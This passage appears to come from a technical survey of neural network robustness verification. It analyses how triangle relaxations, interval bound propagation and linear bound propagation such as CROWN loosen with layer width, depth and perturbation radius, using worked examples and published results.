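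A single hidden layer can also produce loose bounds in a trained network. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1. Its error under PGD attack was 15%. The semidefinite relaxation failed to certify 20% of the images, so at least 80% were robust, but the triangle relaxation failed to certify 97%. The triangle relaxation's pre-activation bounds were exact, as they always are in a first layer, so the looseness came entirely from relaxing the units separately. On a typical image, 75% of the hidden units could switch between active and inactive.

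A second network in the same test also had 500 units, but its developers had trained it to do well under Wong and Kolter's bound. Only 20% of its units could switch between active and inactive for a typical image, and the triangle relaxation left 22% of the images uncertified, compared with 20% for the semidefinite relaxation. The looseness depends on how many units are unstable and how their errors combine. Training can change both, so width alone does not determine how loose the approximation is for a trained network.

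### Output weights of both signs

The levelling off at √d occurs partly because the outputs are summed with positive weights. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other in such a sum. In a very wide layer, every corner of the box then produces a real output of at least roughly 0.4m√d, which grows in proportion to m, as the triangle's maximum does. A margin, by contrast, is the difference between two scores, so it normally weights some hidden units positively and others negatively.

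Suppose we keep the same random layer but give each unit an output weight of +1 or −1 at random. At x = 0, the triangle allows each positively weighted unit to contribute up to d/2 and each negatively weighted one up to 0, so the triangle maximum is on average at least md/4. To bound the true maximum, we can use the contraction inequality, a standard result in probability. It implies that with random output signs, removing the ReLUs cannot lower the average maximum. Without them, the output is linear in x and its maximum is again a sum of absolute column sums, about 0.8d√m. The average triangle maximum is therefore at least 0.31√m times the average true maximum, whatever the number of inputs. With 10,000 units, this ratio is at least 31, compared with about 12 for summed outputs, and it does not level off as m grows.

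The same argument works for a box that is not centred on the origin, and it then brings in the radius. Take an untrained layer with normally distributed weights of variance 1/d and output weights of ±1/√m, again with random signs. The contraction inequality limits the average amount by which the real output can rise above its value at the centre of the box. The limit is about 0.8ε√d, which happens to be r, the largest change in the pre-activation of a single hidden unit. It does not depend on width. The relaxed output can rise by at least (r − |c|)/2 times 1/√m for every unstable unit with a positive output weight, and about half of the units have one. Dividing the relaxed rise by the real one gives an overstatement of at least

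(√m/4) × h,

where h is the average of (r − |c|)/r over all the units in the layer, with stable units counted as 0. So h depends on the radius and √m on the width, and the two multiply.

If the centres c follow a normal distribution, as in Tang's analysis, h depends only on t, which is r divided by the standard deviation of c. h is about 0.4t when t is small and approaches 1 as t grows. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the overstatement.

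| Width | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 8,000 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 13.6 |

At small radii, quadrupling the width raises the bound about as much as doubling the radius. At large radii, h levels off and only width continues to raise the bound. For the fully connected digit layer discussed earlier, ε = 0.1 gave r of about 2.2, with the standard deviation of c at most 1. The overstatement for a layer of 500 such units would therefore be at least about 3.6 before training.

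These figures are averages over random output signs, and they compare only upward movements from the centre. They are also lower bounds, so the true overstatement may be larger. The argument doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because its weights are correlated.

### The width law for interval bounds

As the earlier subtraction example showed, interval bounds do not track how units vary together, even when every unit is stable. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem. In the paper's toy steering network, two hidden units, both always on, compute 2x + 3y and x + y, where x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5. The output is the first minus the second, or x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Interval bounds give 0 to 22, so they cannot prove that the output stays below a safety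 limit of 20.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* derives how this effect depends on width. It starts with a two-layer linear network that has n hidden units and no ReLUs. This network is a single linear map, so its exact output range is easy to compute. Relaxations that track the linear dependence on the input, including the triangle relaxation, are exact for this network, but interval bounds are not.

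To see why, pick one input and one output. There are n paths between them, one through each hidden unit, and each path has a weight product p: the weight into the hidden unit times the weight out of it. Moving the input by ε moves the output by ε(p₁ + … + pₙ). The exact range therefore depends on

|p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ|,

while interval bounds use

|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|.

The exact calculation multiplies the two weight matrices and then takes absolute values. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying, so a positive path cannot cancel a negative one. Both calculations then add up the contributions of the different inputs to get the radius of the output range.

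If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, each path product is as likely to be positive as negative. The sum of n such products has typical size proportional to √n, and the sum of their absolute values is proportional to n. The constants are easy to find. With both layers' weights scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average of |p| is 2/π, so the interval sum averages 2n/π. The plain sum has a standard deviation of √n and is close to normal for large n, so its absolute value averages about √(2n/π). Dividing gives √(π/(2n)). The exact formula for the ratio of the average widths is

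√π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Hidden units n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness ratio | 1 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

A single hidden unit gives exact bounds because there is only one path, so no contributions can cancel. At 500 units, the width for which the paper evaluates the formula, the computed range is about 18 times as wide as the true range. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs. It also does not depend on the perturbation radius, because a linear network's true and computed ranges both grow in proportion to the radius.

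Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, arrive at the same number by a different route. They study random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The smallest upright box around a rotated box is larger than the original, by a factor of about √(2n/π) in n dimensions. For two layers in a row, the exact answer includes this factor only once, because two rotations make one rotation. IBP draws a new upright box after each layer and so pays the factor twice. The ratio is again √(π/(2n)). (They call the inflation the wrapping effect, a term from the numerical study of dynamical systems, and are mainly interested in how it builds up over many layers.)

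A small example shows this without randomness. Let two hidden units compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and let two outputs apply the same operation to the hidden units. The network returns its input unchanged, so inputs between −ε and ε give outputs between −ε and ε. Interval bounds give ±√2·ε for the hidden units and ±2ε for the outputs. Similar networks of width n = 4, 8, 16 and so on also return their input unchanged, and interval bounds overstate their output range by a factor of n. This is much larger than the factor of √n in the random case, so the law describes the usual behaviour at initialisation, not the worst case.

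Adding ReLUs between the layers improves the ratio by a factor that tends to √2. About half of the units are off at a random input, so only n/2 paths remain, and replacing n with n/2 in the formula multiplies the ratio by √2. With 500 units, the ratio would be about 0.08. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports simulated factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a theoretical value of 1.414.

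This ReLU result is for a vanishingly small box, where every unit is stable and the triangle relaxation is exact. Interval bounds therefore get looser with width even when the radius is too small to make any unit unstable. The triangle relaxation gets looser with width only once the box is large enough to make some units unstable.

### Interval widths under different initialisations

An initialisation can stop interval bounds from growing without making them tighter in relative terms. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate how much wider the average interval becomes from one layer to the next. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, they find a factor of n/2 times the average absolute weight, where the ½ arises because ReLUs cut off half of each interval on average. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, they put the factor at √n/4,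 which is about 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs.

Wide intervals make it hard to start training a network on its own interval bounds, because a loss computed from them is hard to minimise. Shi and colleagues therefore give the weights a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. As in the 1/m row of the cancellation example, weights inversely proportional to width keep the computed range constant. But in a network without biases, smaller weights shrink the true output range by the same factor as the computed one. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* points out that the tightness ratio at initialisation does not depend on the variance of the weights, so no rescaling can raise it. The rescaling can still help with training, but the smaller intervals are not evidence that the bounds have become more accurate.

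### When interval bounds are exact

For a linear network with two layers, interval bounds are exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. Then adding the absolute values of the products, as interval bounds do, gives the same result as taking the absolute value of their sum. With random weights, the chance that all n paths between one input and one output agree in sign is 2 in 2ⁿ. For ten hidden units that is about one in 500, and the condition must hold for all of the network's many input-output pairs.

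Non-negative weights satisfy the condition, but they are not required. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one hidden unit leaves all the path products unchanged, so a network with many negative weights can also have exact interval bounds.

Requiring all paths between a given input and output to agree in sign restricts what the network can compute. Any two inputs and any two outputs are connected by four entries of the combined matrix. For one hidden unit, multiplying the four corresponding path products together uses each of its two incoming and two outgoing weights twice, so the result is a square, which is positive if none of the weights is zero. When the condition holds, the four matrix entries have the same signs as these path products, so their product is also positive and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

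*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* derives from this that, in a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix are free (19 of 100 when d = 10), because the signs in one row and one column determine the rest. A network with the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ breaks this rule, since three of its entries are positive and one is negative. Interval bounds can be exact for it only if some of its weights are zero, for example if each hidden unit copies one input and ignores the other.

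## How looseness in one layer feeds the next

A first-layer unit has exact pre-activation bounds because its inputs can take any value in the box. A second-layer unit takes its inputs from relaxed units, so its bounds include some of their error. The verifier then builds the unit's own triangle relaxation on those bounds, so errors in a deep network compound as well as add up.

### Bounds computed layer by layer

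The verifier starts with the exact bounds of the first layer, which determine the first layer's triangles. To bound a second-layer unit, it minimises and maximises the unit's pre-activation over all values the first layer's triangles allow. These bounds determine the second layer's triangles, which become constraints for the third layer, and so on up to the scores. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) describes a version that solves linear programs at every step. That is slow, so most verifiers use either interval propagation or back-substitution. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) compares the two and notes that a verifier with tighter pre-activation bounds fails on fewer robust inputs.

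Suppose a unit's true pre-activation range has midpoint c and half-width r, and the computed bounds are too wide by δ at each end. The verifier then builds the triangle that a first-layer unit would have with r + δ in place of r. Slack from earlier layers thus acts on a unit exactly like a larger perturbation radius, and it does two kinds of damage:

- If the unit really is unstable, its triangle gets bigger. A small slack δ adds between δ/2 and δ to the largest gap.
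- If the unit is really stable, nothing happens until r + δ exceeds |c|. Beyond that point the verifier treats the unit as unstable and gives it a triangle it should not have.

Slack that does not reach zero disappears. The verifier replaces the ReLU with an exact equation, and the width of the interval plays no further part. (This is not true of interval bounds, which pass on the full width of any unit that is on.)

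Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that verifiers that add case-splitting or extra constraints to linear relaxations do well at small perturbation radii but typically deteriorate at larger ones. Semidefinite relaxations do not avoid the problem, because in deep networks they also need tight bounds on the hidden layers.

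### A second-layer unit that is really off

The cancelling pair from the previous section shows how loose bounds can make a stable unit appear unstable. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), with x between −ε and ε. A second-layer unit subtracts one from the other and adds a bias of −0.3. Its true pre-activation is always −0.3, so it is off for every ε.

The triangle relaxation allows the difference to be anything from −ε/2 to ε/2, so the second-layer unit gets the bounds −0.3 − ε/2 and −0.3 + ε/2. When ε exceeds 0.6, the upper bound is positive and the verifier classifies the unit as unstable.

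With m pairs and output weights of ±1/√m, the computed range of the sum is ±√m·ε/2. The unit then counts as unstable once

ε > 0.6/√m.

For 100 pairs the threshold is 0.06, a tenth of the threshold for one pair, although the unit's true behaviour has not changed. Only the product ε√m matters here, so quadrupling the width has the same effect as doubling the radius. Interval bounds give ±√m·ε for the sum, which halves the thresholds to 0.3 for one pair and 0.03 for 100.

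Past the threshold, the unit's own relaxation also adds outputs that the unit can't produce. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, its pre-activation bounds are −0.8 and 0.2. The real output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.2 overall and up to 0.16 when the pre-activation is zero.

### Slack that dies out and slack that grows

To extend the example to more layers, let the second layer consist of 100 pairs of these units, and let every unit in the third layer combine them in the same way, with weights of ±1/√m and a bias of −0.3. Later layers repeat the pattern. In the real network, every pre-activation after the first layer is −0.3.

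Suppose the verifier's bounds for one layer are −0.3 − s and −0.3 + s. If s is at most 0.3, it knows that the units are off, and the next layer's bounds are exact. If s is larger, each unit has a largest gap of (s² − 0.09)/(2s). All the units in a layer have this gap at the same point, where their shared pre-activation is zero, so the relaxation can use all the gaps at once. The next layer's slack is therefore

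s′ = √m(s² − 0.09)/(2s).

The table follows the slack through four layers for m = 100.

| ε | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.065 | 0.325 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 39 |

At ε = 0.065 the second layer looks unstable, but the slack it passes on is too small for the third layer's bounds to reach zero, so the error disappears. At ε = 0.07 the slack grows from layer to layer. The threshold between the two cases is s′ = s, which gives s = 0.3/√(1 − 2/√m). For 100 pairs, s is about 0.335, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.067.

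Well above this radius, each layer multiplies the slack by about √m/2, which is 5 for 100 pairs and 50 for 10,000. With four pairs or fewer, the factor is at most 1, and the slack shrinks at any radius. The bounds for a deep network of this kind can therefore go from exact to useless within a very small range of ε, but only if the network is wide enough. The change is probably more gradual in real networks, because their units have different biases, reach zero at different inputs and only partly cancel.

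### Wong and Kolter's bound, term by term

Wong and Kolter derive a lower bound on the margin in which the contribution of every unstable unit is visible. Their method replaces each ReLU with a straight line, so the margin becomes a linear function of the input with coefficients k₁, …, k_d, plus constants. The bound is

M₀ − ε(|k₁| + … + |k_d|) − Σ |qⱼ|gⱼ.

M₀ is the value at the centre of the box without the corrections in the last term. It is the margin there of a linear network in which each unit that is on copies its pre-activation, each unit that is off outputs zero, and each unstable unit multiplies its pre-activation by u/(u − ℓ). M₀ equals the real margin at the centre if there are no unstable units, and usually differs from it otherwise.

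The second term is the penalty for the perturbation. Moving input i can lower the linearised margin by up to ε|kᵢ|, where kᵢ is the margin's sensitivity to that input. The penalty is the sum of these losses, because a box lets every input move independently. The penalty alone does not make the bound loose, since an attacker could lower the margin by exactly this amount in a network with no unstable units.

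The last term is a sum over unstable units. Here qⱼ is the coefficient that the later layers put on the unit's output, and gⱼ = −uℓ/(u − ℓ) is the largest gap of its triangle. If qⱼ is negative, a higher output lowers the margin, so the bound has to use the triangle's upper line. At a pre-activation of zero that line has height gⱼ, which costs |qⱼ|gⱼ. If qⱼ is positive, the bound uses a lower line, which passes through the origin, and the correction is zero. (The lower line can still cause error, but the error then sits in M₀ and the penalty.)

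The network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 has one unstable unit, with ℓ = −1 and u = 1. If the larger number is the rival's score and the correct class always scores 1.2, the margin is 1.2 − x₂ − z. The unit's output z has coefficient −1 in the margin and the relaxation has slope ½, so the linearised margin has coefficient −½ on each input. The centre value is 1.2 − ½ = 0.7, the penalty is ½ × (½ + ½) = 0.5 and the correction is 1 × ½ = 0.5. Subtracting the penalty and the correction from the centre value gives −0.3, the same bound as the linear program. The true worst case is 0.2, so the bound is too low by 0.5, which is exactly the size of the correction.

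The same formula gives a lower bound on the pre-activation of the second-layer unit with m pairs. The coefficients on x cancel, so there is no penalty, and the bound is −0.3 minus m corrections of (1/√m) × ε/2 each. The corrections total √m × ε/2, so the bound drops as the width m or the radius ε grows.

### The backward pass

A single pass from the output to the input produces all three terms:

1. Start with a coefficient of +1 on the correct score and −1 on the rival.
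2. At each affine layer, multiply the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix, which gives a coefficient q for every hidden unit's output. Add the biases, multiplied by their coefficients, to a running total.
3. At each ReLU, set the coefficient to zero if the unit is off, keep it if the unit is on, and multiply it by u/(u − ℓ) if the unit is unstable. For an unstable unit with negative q, also subtract |q|g from the total.
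4. At the input, the coefficients are k₁, …, k_d. Add their value at the centre and subtract the penalty.

This is almost the same as the backpropagation that computes gradients in training. Backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, depending on whether the unit is on for that one input, whereas the bound uses a fraction for units that could be either on or off.

The pass requires ℓ and u for every hidden unit, and it can also compute them. Starting with a coefficient of +1 on a hidden pre-activation, instead of on a score, gives its lower bound, and starting with −1 gives the negative of its upper bound. Wong and Kolter's algorithm does this for every unit in the second layer, sorts the units into on, off and unstable, and then moves on to the third layer. Computing the bounds directly takes one forward pass for every input dimension and one more from every unstable unit, so unstable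 units add to the running time as well as to the error. Wong and Kolter say this computation is the part of their method that scales worst, and they consider it infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a large photograph dataset.

If a share p of a layer's n units is unstable, the layer has np possible corrections, and roughly half of them are non-zero if the coefficients are as often negative as positive. Widening the layer raises n. Enlarging the radius raises p, because more units pass their thresholds, and it also raises each g. In later layers, p rises further because ℓ and u are loose.

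An early unit's gap can therefore affect the final bound in two ways. It adds its own correction, multiplied by the coefficient from the later layers, and it widens the bounds of later units, which enlarges their corrections. Wong and Kolter say this gives the adversary too much "freedom", because the adversary can choose activations in the later layers that no actual input produces. Tang bounds the total error in terms of the vertical widths of the relaxed regions in each layer.

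### Carrying dependence back to the input

The backward pass is an example of linear bound propagation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) distinguishes linear methods, which pass linear functions from the output to the input, from interval methods, which pass intervals from the input to the output.

The direction matters because it determines when each method takes absolute values. A network that stacks ten of the previous section's layers, which compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, returns its input plus a constant if the biases keep every hidden unit on. Interval bounds take absolute values at every layer and widen by a factor of √2 each time, so inputs between −ε and ε give an output interval of half-width 32ε. Linear bound propagation multiplies the coefficients back through all ten layers, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel, and takes absolute values only at the input. The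 coefficients there are 1 and 0, so it returns the exact half-width ε.

With unstable units, linear bound propagation still cancels the linear parts, but the corrections never cancel because each is a gap times the absolute value of a coefficient. In the deep network of pairs, the slack in the interval bounds follows s′ = √m(s − 0.3) when s is above 0.3. When s is far above 0.3, the slack grows by a factor of about √m per layer, compared with √m/2 for the triangle. So once the units are unstable, the errors of both methods grow exponentially with depth.

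Many verifiers mix interval and linear bounds. Tang describes a family of methods that differ in how many layers they go back for each bound. Going back zero layers everywhere gives IBP. Going back to the input for every layer gives Fast-Lin and CROWN, two standard linear methods. Using intervals for the hidden layers and going back only from the final layer gives CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation. Tang's version also keeps whichever of the interval and linear bounds is tighter, since the linear one is not always better. For example, a lower line with slope ½ allows an output of −ε/2 from ReLU(x), while the interval lower bound is 0.

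*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes Luna, a verifier that first runs IBP through the whole network and then uses backward passes to recompute bounds only for the units that IBP leaves unstable. This saves computation because a unit is provably stable if its interval stays on one side of zero, even if the interval is loose. Luna can also skip the backward passes for hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP does, but this makes its bounds looser.

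### Choosing the lower slopes

Since any lower slope α from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier can search for the one that gives the best final bound. Suppose a unit's pre-activation x ranges from ℓ = −1 to u = 2, and the margin is ReLU(x). The true minimum is 0, and α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0. Wong and Kolter's slope is u/(u − ℓ) = ⅔, which gives −⅔. CROWN uses the same area rule as DeepPoly, which sets α = 1 here and gives −1.

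If the margin is instead ReLU(x) − x, its minimum is also 0, but now α = 1 gives the exact bound, α = ⅔ gives −⅔ and α = 0 gives −2. The unit and its bounds are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on ℓ and u can choose the best slope for both. The choice must also account for how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore uses gradients to tighten the bounds, a method now known as α-CROWN. It treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, computes how the final bound changes with each one, and moves them in the direction that raises the bound. Luna does this with projected gradient descent, which moves any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The search can stop at any time and still return a valid certificate.

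Flexible slopes take more computation than Wong and Kolter's parallel lines, which let one set of matrix products serve every unit in a layer. When the lines have different slopes, the multiplier at a unit depends on the sign of its coefficient, which varies with the quantity the verifier is bounding. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* explains that CROWN therefore needs a separate product for each hidden unit it bounds.

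If ℓ and u stay fixed, the best slopes can only match the bound from the triangle's linear program, because Wong and Kolter show that maximising their bound over all the slopes is the dual of that program. But the bounds on hidden layers also depend on slopes, as *Fastened CROWN* points out. Tuning the slopes used to compute ℓ and u makes the later triangles smaller, so the final bound can be tighter than the one a linear program gives with the original triangles.

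Choosing better slopes cannot remove the error for the cancelling pair. The lower bound on the difference is αx − (x + ε)/2. Its minimum over the box is highest at α = ½, where it is still −ε/2. The two units always have the same pre-activation, so the reachable combinations form the diagonal of a square, but α-CROWN chooses lines that must hold on the whole square. Chiu and colleagues call this kind of error geometric loss. They call the other source of error functional loss, which comes from choosing poor lines for a given region, and they show that the best slopes eliminate it within a layer when the region is a box.

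### Interval bounds in deep random networks

For interval bounds, depth is harmful even without any ReLUs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves this for linear networks with at least two layers. It assumes that all the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Each layer can have its own variance. If the network has L layers and its narrowest hidden layer has n units, then

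tightness ratio ≤ τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋,

where τ(n) is the two-layer ratio from the previous section, about √(π/(2n)), and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The ratio here is the average true width divided by the average computed width, which is not in general the average of the ratios of individual networks.

The proof groups the layers in pairs. By the two-layer result, multiplying the matrices within a pair before taking absolute values gives, on average, τ times what interval bounds give. Taking absolute values between the pairs gives an upper limit on the exact range. Because the pairs are independent, their average factors multiply.

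This limit ignores cancellation between pairs. Under the same assumptions, we can calculate the ratio exactly when all the hidden layers have n units. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weights. Each hidden layer multiplies the average interval width by n times the average absolute weight, or about 0.8nσ. In the exact calculation, one input's effect on a hidden layer is a vector, and each further layer of n units multiplies its length by about σ√n. Dividing the first multiplier by the second gives τ(n) for each hidden layer, so the ratio is τ(n)^(L−1). The table shows how many times wider the computed range is than the true one.

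| Layers L | n = 100, corollary | n = 100, exact | n = 500, corollary | n = 500, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 8 | 8 | at least 18 | 18 |
| 4 | at least 64 | 510 | at least 320 | 5,700 |
| 6 | at least 510 | 33,000 | at least 5,700 | 1.8 million |

The overstatement grows faster with width in deeper networks. Quadrupling the width doubles the overstatement in a two-layer network but multiplies it by about 32 in a six-layer one. The radius doesn't affect these ratios. Linear bound propagation is exact for all of these networks, so depth loosens it only through unstable units.

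A randomly initialised ReLU network on a very small box should behave similarly. Each hidden layer's factor improves by about √2, as in the two-layer case, but the ratio still falls exponentially with depth. Training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, so the formula does not apply to trained networks.

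## Measurements on random and ordinary networks

Measuring how loose a relaxation is requires the true output set, which is usually too hard to compute. Wong and Kolter avoided this problem by using random networks with only two inputs, two outputs, and four hidden layers of 100 units each. They drew the biases from a standard normal distribution and the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer.

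### True and relaxed sets in the plane

With two inputs, the input box is a square. Wong and Kolter covered it densely with points and ran the network on each one, which gives the true output set almost exactly. Because the network also has only two outputs, they could plot this set together with the relaxed set, which they did for perturbation radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

At ε = 0.05 the two sets nearly coincide. The relaxed set becomes too large as the radius grows, and the excess is obvious at ε = 0.25. Wong and Kolter show this only in pictures and give no numbers for the size of the excess.

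If the box is centred on the origin, we estimate that about 10 of the 400 hidden units actually switch on or off within it at ε = 0.05, 20 at ε = 0.1 and 50 at ε = 0.25. At small radii, the total gap in a layer grows roughly with the square of ε, while the true output set grows in proportion to ε. The excess from the first layer, relative to the true set, should therefore be about five times larger at ε = 0.25 than at ε = 0.05. Later layers add to this because their pre-activation bounds also get looser.

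Wong and Kolter warn that "not too much should be read into these experiments with random networks". One reason for caution is that trained weights are correlated, unlike random ones. Another is that these networks have only two inputs, so the pre-activation of a first-layer unit changes by only about 1.1ε in each direction, compared with about 22ε for a fully connected unit that reads a 784-pixel digit. A radius of 0.25 here moves a first-layer unit about as far as a radius of 0.013 would on the digit. The close match at ε = 0.05 therefore does not mean that the bounds would be tight at ε = 0.05 on images.

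Every hidden layer in these networks has 100 units, so the pictures are evidence only about the perturbation radius, not about whether wider layers have looser bounds.

### Interval bounds on the same network

Wong and Kolter also report interval bounds for one of the networks at ε = 0.05. Their relaxed set closely matched the true ranges, but the interval bounds did not.

| Output | True range | Interval bounds | Overstatement |
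|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 to 1.85 | −11.68 to 13.47 | about 630 times |
| 2 | −1.33 to −1.29 | −16.36 to 11.48 | about 700 times |

(The true ranges are so narrow that rounding matters. The actual factors could be anywhere from about 500 to 900.)

If these outputs are the scores of two classes, the first class's score is at least 3.1 higher than the second's everywhere in the box, but the interval bounds allow it to be as much as 23 lower. Wong and Kolter call such bounds "essentially vacuous".

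These numbers agree fairly well with the calculation for random networks in the previous section. A hidden layer of 100 units should make interval bounds about 8 times too wide, or 5.6 times after accounting for the ReLUs. Over four hidden layers, the factor is about 1,000. The same calculation predicts an interval about 29 wide, and the reported intervals are 25 and 28 wide.

The intervals grow this much partly because wide intervals prevent the verifier from identifying which units are stable. The table below estimates the share of units in each hidden layer that actually switch at ε = 0.05, and the share that would be classified as unstable under interval bounds if the hidden layers had 25, 100 or 400 units. The estimates assume a box centred on the origin and the same distribution of weights and biases.

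| Hidden layer | Really switch | Unstable, 25 units | Unstable, 100 units | Unstable, 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 13% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 26% | 99% | 100% |

The share of units that actually switch does not depend on width. But with 100 units per layer, interval bounds mark nearly every unit in the fourth layer as unstable, and with 400 they do so by the third layer. A triangle relaxation built on these bounds would have to relax almost every unit in those layers. Wong and Kolter avoid this by computing the pre-activation bounds with their own method.

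### Replacing every ReLU with its upper line

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, studied how the error grows with depth and radius. They used interval bounds ℓ and u for every unit to replace each ReLU with the upper line of its triangle relaxation. Every step is then affine, so the whole network is a single affine map. They ran the original and linearised networks on the same inputs and recorded the largest difference in any output.

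The reason for choosing this network is a theorem that a linear objective over the relaxed outputs at a fixed input always has an optimum where each unit is either on its upper line or on the ReLU's graph. With N units there are 2ᴺ such combinations, ranging from the original network to the fully linearised one.

One experiment tested the effect of depth using 30 random networks with 1 to 30 hidden layers. Each network had 100 inputs and 10 outputs. Each hidden layer had a random width from 2 to 100, and the weights and biases were uniform between −1 and 1. The linearised networks were computed for a box of radius 0.025 around the origin, and the difference between them was averaged over 100,000 random inputs. This average grew exponentially with depth, but as a share of the upper interval bound on the output, it grew roughly linearly.

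To test the effect of radius, they trained two small image classifiers:

- The network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had one hidden layer of 32 units and reached 90% test accuracy.
- The network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and reached 76%.

For each class they picked one image and increased the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 random inputs from the box at each step. The average difference grew linearly with the radius for every class in both datasets. The share of inputs on which the two networks chose different classes rose abruptly, at a radius that varied between classes, and approached 1 at radii of 0.5 and above.

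### What the linearised network measures

The linearised network gives only one of the many outputs that the relaxed set allows at each input, so it can be exact even when the relaxed set is very loose. In the cancelling pair, both units compute ReLU(x). Linearisation replaces both with the same upper line, so their difference is still 0, but the relaxed set allows any difference from −ε/2 to ε/2. Adding more such pairs widens the relaxed range but leaves the linearised network's error at 0. The experiments therefore give only a lower limit on the relaxation's worst error, and this limit may not grow with width even when the worst error does.

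The error grows exponentially with depth because the interval bounds widen exponentially. At the centre of the box, every unit of the linearised network outputs the midpoint of its interval bounds. If a pre-activation is midway between ℓ and u, the upper line gives u/2, which is midway between 0 and u, and the next affine step maps midpoints to midpoints. So the error at the centre is the distance from the real output to the midpoint of its interval bounds. With these random weights, a layer of 51 units (the average width) makes the intervals about 13 times wider, while typical real activations grow only about threefold. A relaxation with tighter pre-activation bounds could have a much lower growth rate.

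Papamichail and colleagues did not scale the weights to the width of the layer, so the real outputs also grow exponentially with depth. To account for this growth, they divided the error by the upper interval bound, which they treat as the size of the output space. In a deep network, that bound is far larger than the true range, so dividing by the true range would give a much steeper rise than the linear one they report. They also used only one network at each depth, with randomly chosen widths, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth.

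Another problem is the range of the random inputs. According to the paper, they came from the whole cube between −1 and 1, but the relaxation is valid only for inputs between −0.025 and 0.025. A random input has all 100 coordinates in the smaller range with probability about 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so essentially none of the 100,000 inputs was in the box. About 70% of the first-layer pre-activations would fall outside their bounds, where the upper line no longer bounds the ReLU from above. The averages therefore do not measure the relaxation's error. The exponential trend would probably still appear with inputs from the right box, since the interval midpoints dominate in deep networks. The linear rise in the relative error is less certain. It would have to stop eventually, because inside the box both outputs lie between 0 and the upper bound, so the relative error cannot exceed 1.

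The image experiments do not have this fault, because their inputs come from the same box as the relaxation. Their linear growth matches the gap formula for a single unit well beyond the threshold. At ε = 0.1, the smallest non-zero radius in the experiment, at least 97% of the first-layer units would already be unstable before training. The tested radii are too far apart to show the bend at smaller radii, where certificates are most likely to succeed.

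Random inputs are also a poor guide to the worst case. In a box with 784 dimensions, the effects of the pixels mostly cancel, so a random input typically moves a first-layer pre-activation only about a fortieth as far as the worst input does. Nearly all the samples therefore behave like the centre of the box. This probably explains the step in the disagreement between the two networks. The upper lines shift each class score by an amount that depends on the radius but hardly on the sample, so when the shift changes which score is highest, it does so for most samples at once.

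If the linearised network picks a different class from the original at even one point in the box, a triangle relaxation with the same interval bounds cannot certify the box. Certification must therefore fail at or before the radius where the step begins, and may fail much earlier because other points in the relaxed set can be worse.

Interval bounds give the smallest interval that contains the outputs of a one-layer network, but the paper is wrong to claim this for networks of any depth. The cancelling pair is a counterexample, since its output is always 0 but interval bounds give −ε to ε. The proof shows that each layer's interval is the smallest for the box that enters the layer, but this box already contains combinations of activations that the network cannot produce.

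The paper also uses "sound" and "complete" in the reverse of the usual sense. It calls convex relaxations complete but unsound because they include every output the network can produce and some it cannot, and it says they can verify claims that do not hold for the network. For a safety claim, however, a relaxation's only possible error is failing to verify a true claim. This is consistent with the paper's discussion of robustness, which notes that the exact method certifies every region that the relaxation certifies.

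### Certified radii of ordinarily trained networks

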